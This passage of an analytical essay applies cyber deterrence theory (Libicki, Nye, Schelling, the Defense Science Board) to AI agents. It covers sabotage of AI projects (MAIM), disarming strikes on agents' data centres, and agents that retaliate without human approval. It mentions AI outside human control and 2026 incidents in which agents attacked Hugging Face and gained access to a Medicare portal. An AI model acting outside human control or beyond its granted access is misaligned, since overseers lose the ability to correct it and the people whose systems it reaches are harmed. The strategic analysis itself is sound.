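The attacks in Europe that autumn did more physical harm. Intruders set hundreds of supermarket refrigerators as high as 49°C, according to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*. A Persian-language report on Head Topics says that the attacks affected about 700 shops, spoiled food and started fires, and that a second wave on 2 November reached at least nine countries. France blamed a cyber unit of the Revolutionary Guards, but Iran denied responsibility. France's public response was legal and diplomatic. It issued three arrest warrants, summoned Iran's ambassador and sought European sanctions.

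Iran's reputation for hacking did not prevent the attacks of 2025 or 2026. Its missiles did not prevent them either, so the failure was not unique to cyber weapons. But Israel and the United States could reasonably have expected Iran's cyber retaliation to be bearable, and so far it has been.

### A reprisal of the right size

Libicki argues that a threatened reprisal must be painful enough to outweigh the aggressor's gains, yet mild enough that the aggressor believes the threat. Cyber retaliation fits only a narrow range of offences. It adds little against a state that already expects an air campaign or a nuclear attack, and blacking out a city over a minor offence would be so disproportionate that the threat would be hard to believe. The United States has also endorsed a United Nations norm against attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime, which covers many of the targets whose loss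 would hurt most.

Cyberattacks can hurt leaders without doing much harm to the public, so the leaders might lack the evidence they need to justify hitting back. Despite this advantage, Libicki expects cyber weapons to contribute only modestly to deterrence, and would brandish them only against aggression that comes through cyberspace.

After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled a retaliatory air strike, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian computer systems instead. American officials later told the New York Times that the cyberattack had wiped a database the Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers, and that Iran was still trying to repair the damage two months later. The operation may have made covert attacks on shipping harder for a while, but it did not stop Iran from openly seizing a British-flagged tanker in July.

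Libicki warned in 2018, as Baliga and colleagues did later, that a cyber option might weaken deterrence by replacing a harsher reprisal. In 2019 the United States carried out a cyberattack instead of an air strike. But Trump said he cancelled the air strike because it would have killed about 150 people, so he might well have cancelled it even without a cyber alternative.

### What states rely on instead

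In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye argues that a state can answer a cyberattack with economic, diplomatic or military punishment instead of another cyberattack. He adds three other ways to discourage attacks: good defences, norms that damage the reputation of attackers who break them, and entanglement, meaning economic ties so close that an attacker would also hurt itself. The United States imposed sanctions on North Korea after the Sony attack and expelled 35 Russian officials after the 2016 election interference.

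States rarely use military force to retaliate for cyberattacks, and Borghard and Lonergan attribute this to the limited damage that cyberattacks have done so far. They cite a survey of incidents from 2000 to 2014 in which rival states mostly answered low-level intrusions with similar ones. But they warn that a state with a lot at stake and no suitable cyber weapon might use conventional force. A crippling first strike would create those conditions. A threat to answer such a strike with missiles or bombers is therefore easier to believe than the same threat against an ordinary intrusion, and it does not depend on implants in the enemy's networks.

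Missiles and bombers depend on computers too, and an enemy could try to disable them in its opening attack. In a 2013 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that the military could not protect all its systems against the most capable states and should instead secure a small force well enough to fight through any cyberattack. The board wanted to protect the nuclear forces and selected conventional weapons. For example, the air force might set aside 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds, give them no other duties and isolate their systems from the rest.

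The conventional part of this force would let a president punish a severe cyberattack without using nuclear weapons. Richard Clarke and Steven Andreasen, two former White House officials, objected that year to the nuclear part. They thought few would believe a threat to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that making such a threat would encourage other countries to make it too.

In its 2017 report on cyber deterrence, the board expected the most capable adversaries to be able to overcome the defences of American infrastructure for at least another decade, so the United States would have to rely heavily on the threat of punishment. It called for a "thin line" of strike systems that could survive a major cyberattack and still retaliate. The board saw some use for cyber retaliation, since it included offensive cyber forces in this line alongside nuclear and long-range conventional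 weapons. But in its 2013 report, as quoted by Borghard and Lonergan, it had written that offensive cyber "will always be a fragile capability" against defenders who keep improving. A president with such a mixed force could use cyber weapons for a limited reprisal and would still have missiles and aircraft if the cyber weapons failed.

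## What follows for AI agents that would fight each other in software?

AI agents that fought each other only in software could not fall back on missiles and aircraft, as a government can when its cyber weapons fail. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using software tools and networks. States could give agents much of the work their hackers do now, and some researchers worry about agents that escape human control. Very little seems to have been published on whether one agent could keep a secure second strike against another. Strategists writing about attacking a rival's AI have mostly discussed sabotaging the projects that build it.

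### Sabotage between AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to threaten any rival that tries on its own to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says states would threaten cyberattacks on data centres and even military strikes on the computers and power supplies that AI training needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough, but describes its stability as uncertain.

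MAIM does not depend on retaliation, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state would sabotage a project as soon as it saw an imminent threat, rather than wait for an attack. It would therefore need no secure second strike. Deterrence would not require attribution either, because a project's owner can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax.

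MAIM works mainly by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. If success would be worth 100 to the state, the project costs 10, and sabotage would leave it with nothing, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because protecting the project would use up resources and refusing to negotiate would reveal the state's intentions.

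Cyberattacks may not be reliable enough for this purpose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that very few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. Iran's attempts at retaliation and the attacks on Ukraine support this. But sabotage requires less damage than retaliation does. Stuxnet set back Iran's enrichment programme without hurting the Iranian public, and a similar attack on an AI project might delay it by months.

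Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect AI projects to become harder to attack, partly because the projects could use many AI systems to fix bugs in their own software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at the wrong data centre and start a nuclear crisis. They doubt MAIM could last anyway, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that it will hold for some years while states agree on ways to verify each other's work.

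### A race with no second strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform all human cognitive tasks. In the simplest version, the first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π its AI works as intended and it wins a prize, V, while its rival gets nothing. With probability 1 − π the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

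- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so D cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state should deploy as soon as V exceeds I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy and D is the cost of retaliation if it doesn't. A state that holds back suffers no retaliation, so D no longer cancels out. The state should strike only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. With I at 1 and π at 0.5, the thresholds are:

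| Cost D | Deploy AGI if V is above | Launch a nuclear first strike if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 |

Tan concludes that the AGI race has no credible second strike, because the winner would immediately dominate the loser in every domain. The model assumes this dominance, and relaxing the assumption changes the result. Suppose that after the leader's AI succeeds, the follower still has a chance q of inflicting damage R on the leader. The threshold for deployment becomes I/π + qR. If q is 0.5 and R is 20, the threshold rises from 2 to 12. Even an unreliable ability to retaliate would thus discourage haste, provided it survived its owner's defeat in the race.

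The two cases also differ in that waiting preserves the peace in the nuclear case, while in the AGI case the rival deploys anyway. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled the earlier choice of whether to race. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of being first. The lack of a second strike therefore matters most once both sides believe the race has begun.

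### Keeping retaliatory agents in peacetime

Applying Wohlstetter's six requirements to agents involves a lot of inference, because there is no public record of two agents trying to disarm each other. The closest designs are defensive. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) describes software that would run on a military vehicle's computers, hide from enemy malware and destroy it. Its designers expected jamming and radio silence to make remote control impossible much of the time. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), which draws on the same NATO research group's work, also describes an agent that would operate alone in most cases.

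An agent of that kind works on its owner's machines, so its mistakes mostly harm its owner. A retaliatory agent would wait inside the enemy's networks, where a mistake could start a war. An ordinary implant does little until it receives a command, but an agent chooses its own steps. Every additional agent adds to the risk. If each of 1,000 agents had a one in 100,000 chance of attacking by mistake in any year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 10 per cent.

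Agents might also make a reserve less alarming. Andrew Lohn suggests in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that a defender who captured an AI agent could question it about its purpose, which nobody can do with today's implants. Learning that the agent had orders to attack only in retaliation might reassure the defender. But Lohn points out that the owner could probably change those orders quickly with an update, so the defender would still learn little about what the agent might do later.

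A state could also learn how serious a threat is without its enemy revealing an exploit or constructing a zero-knowledge proof. Lohn expects organizations to test their defences with AI attackers similar to the ones their adversaries have. If a government's test blacked out a copy of its power grid, it would have good reason to believe that a rival's agents could black out the real one. The test would also show the government what to repair, so the threat would last only where repairs were slow or too expensive.

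### Why a disarming strike may pay

Agents differ most from human hackers in their ability to survive an attack. Libicki thought a cyber force was nearly impossible to disarm because its talent was in people's heads and its computers were cheap to replace. An agent's talent is in its model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI system has learned, and it can't act unless suitable chips run them. Lohn notes that the most capable AI systems rely on expensive chips in large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling.

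An enemy could therefore attack the agent itself by corrupting its weights, shutting down the machines that run them, or bombing the data centre. When Israel destroyed the Tehran compound of Iran's hackers, the survivors kept operating over satellite connections. Agents in a destroyed data centre could keep operating only if their owner had stored copies elsewhere and had other chips to run them on.

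This could reverse Libicki's conclusion that preemption is pointless. Suppose a surprise attack would gain a state 0.9 if the victim could not reply, and a full reply would reduce that gain by 0.8. The advantage of surprise is then 0.1, and in Schelling's game each side can tolerate up to a 90 per cent chance that the other will attack without good reason. If a first strike could destroy three-quarters of the victim's agents, the reply would reduce the gain by only 0.2, and the advantage would rise to 0.7. Both sides would then attack if that chance was above 30 per cent.

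Stealing a copy of an agent is the quieter way to disarm it. Lohn warns that if a government trains a model on secrets it used to keep in separate compartments, copying that model would be much like stealing all of them. An enemy could also run the copy against its own networks and fix the flaws it found. The owner would still have its agent and might not know that the enemy had already prepared for it.

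Agents also make it harder to distinguish counterforce from countervalue attacks. The data centre that runs a state's retaliatory agents may also serve its banks and hospitals, so an attack meant to punish the state could also disarm it, and the state could mistake an attempt to disarm it for punishment. The computers running an agent outside human control would be both its weapons and a large part of what it had to lose. Any threat serious enough to deter the agent would therefore also threaten to disarm it, which would give it a reason to strike first.

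### Copies and dispersal

The best answer to this argument is that software is easy to copy. A state can store an agent's weights on hundreds of disconnected drives in different places, but it can't quickly duplicate a missile submarine. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) observes that even a low probability of one nuclear weapon surviving could deter a first strike. If an enemy had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 copies, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be 99.4 per cent.

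The outcomes may not be independent, because identical copies have identical weaknesses. If there were also a 10 per cent chance that the enemy could disable every copy in the same way, the chance of at least one surviving would fall to about 89 per cent. If all 100 copies need the same data centre to run, the enemy can stop them all by destroying it. A surviving copy is also worth much less than a surviving warhead, which can destroy a city, because the copy still has to find chips and get into a network before it can do any damage there.

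Whether a disarming strike would be worthwhile therefore depends largely on how much computing power an effective agent needs. If capable AI comes to need much less, Lohn expects it to depend on physical facilities no more than older digital technology does. An owner could then run its agents on ordinary computers around the world, and Libicki's argument would apply to agents almost as well as to people. As long as the best agents need large data centres, copying a reserve protects its knowledge better than its ability to act.

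### Attribution delay against decay

Even the weapons that survive a first strike may stop working while their owner identifies the attacker. Let d be the delay before retaliation and h the half-life of the reserve, the time in which half of its weapons fail. (This h is not Schelling's advantage of surprise.) If the half-life stays constant and the owner builds no more weapons, the share still working after the delay is 2^(−d/h).

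| Delay, d | Half-life, h | d/h | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months (NotPetya) | 4.8 years (BUSBY's exploits) | 0.13 | 91% |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 0.5 | 71% |
| 30 days | 2 weeks | 2.1 | 23% |
| 84 days | 2 weeks | 6 | 1.6% |

The two-week half-life is a guess at what might happen if AI defenders searched every important network after an attack. With a half-life that short, an owner that needed 40 working weapons after 30 days would have to start with about 177. If the first strike destroyed half the reserve before the 30 days began, the owner would need twice as many.

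Two incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long it takes to notice and trace the actions of AI agents, though neither was part of a war between agents. Agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In the other incident, on 18 June, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The US government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

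If the reserve has a half-life of two weeks, a retaliator would still have most of it after a week's delay and almost none after 84 days. A week is probably too optimistic for a war, because a hostile government would not share its records with the victim, whereas OpenAI could investigate its own systems. But a victim would notice a crippling attack much sooner than quiet access to a portal.

Lohn notes that if Russian and Chinese hackers use the same AI to write their code, the code will be less useful for telling them apart. Other clues would remain, such as motives, who owns the servers, and leaders' communications. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) states that the US government usually succeeds in attributing major cyber operations but finds it harder to give the public credible proof.

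That difference matters if everything technical speeds up. When d and h shrink by the same factor, the share still working does not change. But only part of d is technical. After the Viasat attack, American officials reportedly reached a conclusion within 28 days, and governments took another 47 to accuse Russia. Suppose the weapons have a mean life of six months, which is a half-life of about 127 days. Then suppose AI makes both the investigation and the decay ten times faster, while the 47 days of diplomacy stay the same:

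| | Retaliates as soon as officials know | Waits for the public accusation |
|---|---|---|
| At the speed of the Viasat case | 86% still working | 66% still working |
| Investigation and decay ten times faster | 86% still working | 7% still working |

A government that waits to convince its allies would lose nearly all its reserve. Lohn doubts that AI will speed up political events as much as technical work, which gives some reason to expect this pattern. Leaders will still want time to decide whether to risk a war.

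A state might cut the delay to minutes by letting agents retaliate without human approval, but the agents would have to act on the earliest and least reliable evidence. Such a system might have led the United States to attack Iraq's computers in 1998 over an intrusion by three teenagers. Lohn warns that governments may delegate decisions to AI for speed or scale even when the AI decides badly.

Orders also have to reach the agents after a first strike. An owner could instruct an agent to attack if it heard nothing from the owner for 30 days, which would let it retaliate even if every headquarters had been destroyed. But a long network failure could set it off in peacetime, and an enemy that could forge the owner's signal could prevent it from ever attacking.

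### Getting through and doing damage

A retaliating agent has to get past active defences to reach its target. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) considers whether such an agent might fail because it could be too brittle to cope with unexpected situations, especially when an enemy feeds it deceptive information, or too large and noisy to escape detection. On brittleness, the paper argues that network traffic follows precise rules, so an agent that can read responses, adjust its exploits and choose which machine to attack next has an easier task than a robot on a battlefield.

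This reply is reasonable for an ordinary network under normal conditions, but a retaliator would face an enemy that had chosen when to start the war and could have filled its networks with decoys and defensive agents. Lohn points out that an agent hiding on hacked machines may have little memory or computing power, while the defender can run more capable models on better hardware close to the target. An agent working alone inside the enemy's network may therefore be too weak to beat the defences there. The retaliator could instead run a larger model in its own data centre, but would then need a connection that the defender might notice or cut.

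The enemy could also take its most important systems offline. Lohn suggests that AI might make this easier, because an organization with capable AI on its own premises would have less need for the internet. In the rest of the economy, software may become more uniform if a few AI systems write most of it. A retaliator could then attack many targets through the same flaw, though a single fix could protect them all.

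Damage is the requirement that agents might find easier to meet. Lohn notes that human operators now help prevent attacks from having physical effects, and also help with recovery, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. If AI systems replaced these workers, the same attack might black out a city for much longer, so states that automate their infrastructure may make their enemies' threats more convincing.

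It is less clear what would hurt an agent that acts for itself. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), by Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory, says a powerful AI outside human control probably would not share the incentives on which deterrence relies. An agent with backups in many places might also lose little from any single reprisal. But it would need computers to pursue almost any goal, so a threat to enough of them might still influence it. Nobody has been able to test either idea.

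### Possible remedies

Owners could offset decay by producing weapons continuously instead of storing them. Generous and colleagues think constant innovation and a wide variety of attack options could probably always preserve some means of unacceptable retaliation, though at the risk of an arms race. If weapons lasted as long as BUSBY's exploits, an owner would have to finish about six a year to keep 40 working. With a two-week half-life, the owner would have to finish about two a day. AI may well produce exploits that fast, but Lohn expects slower progress on other preparations, such as creating online accounts that look legitimate. Continuous production also doesn't solve the problem of a disarming attack, because the computers that make the weapons would have to survive the first strike.

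Better logging would shorten the delay instead. If weapons had a half-life of two weeks, cutting the delay from 30 days to 15 would raise the share still working from 23 to 48 per cent. If attackers have to use models on an AI company's servers, the company can record what they do and help investigators. This would be most useful against criminals and after accidents, as when OpenAI traced its own agents, but a government running agents on its own computers could keep the logs secret. Hendrycks and Khoja favour inspecting data centres to verify agreements about AI development, and states could in principle extend such inspections to the logs of their cyber agents. But logs detailed enough to prove who attacked might also reveal a state's exploits, so governments would be reluctant to open them.

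For a state, retaliation outside software is more dependable. Its missiles and economic sanctions don't stop working in two weeks, so it has time for a long investigation. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to commit to responses such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. They argue that attackers may now consider the risk acceptable, because private companies own most of the leading AI systems and the government has not said how it would respond. But Generous and colleagues worry that AI could find ways around existing weapons faster than governments can replace them, since building the first Columbia-class missile submarine is expected to take from 2020 to 2031. An AI agent without a state's backing could not impose sanctions or launch missiles.

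Defence has the advantage that it works even when the attacker is unknown, and it doesn't require implants in anyone else's network. An example is a grid that can run safely through an attack. Lohn expects small and medium-sized organizations to benefit most from AI defenders, because they run much of the critical infrastructure and can't afford large security teams. He thinks the advantage might shift several times, with defenders gaining first, expert AI attackers then catching up, and superhuman AI eventually building defences that even superhuman attackers struggle to break. A state that relied on defence would have to withstand the period after attackers caught up and before those stronger defences existed.

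Protecting an agent's own computers would also reduce the advantage of a surprise attack, much as putting missiles in submarines did. But this protection could alarm a rival that relies on MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI development from sabotage in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. From the outside, a heavily protected data centre that holds a reserve for retaliation may look just like one where a state is trying to build superintelligence.
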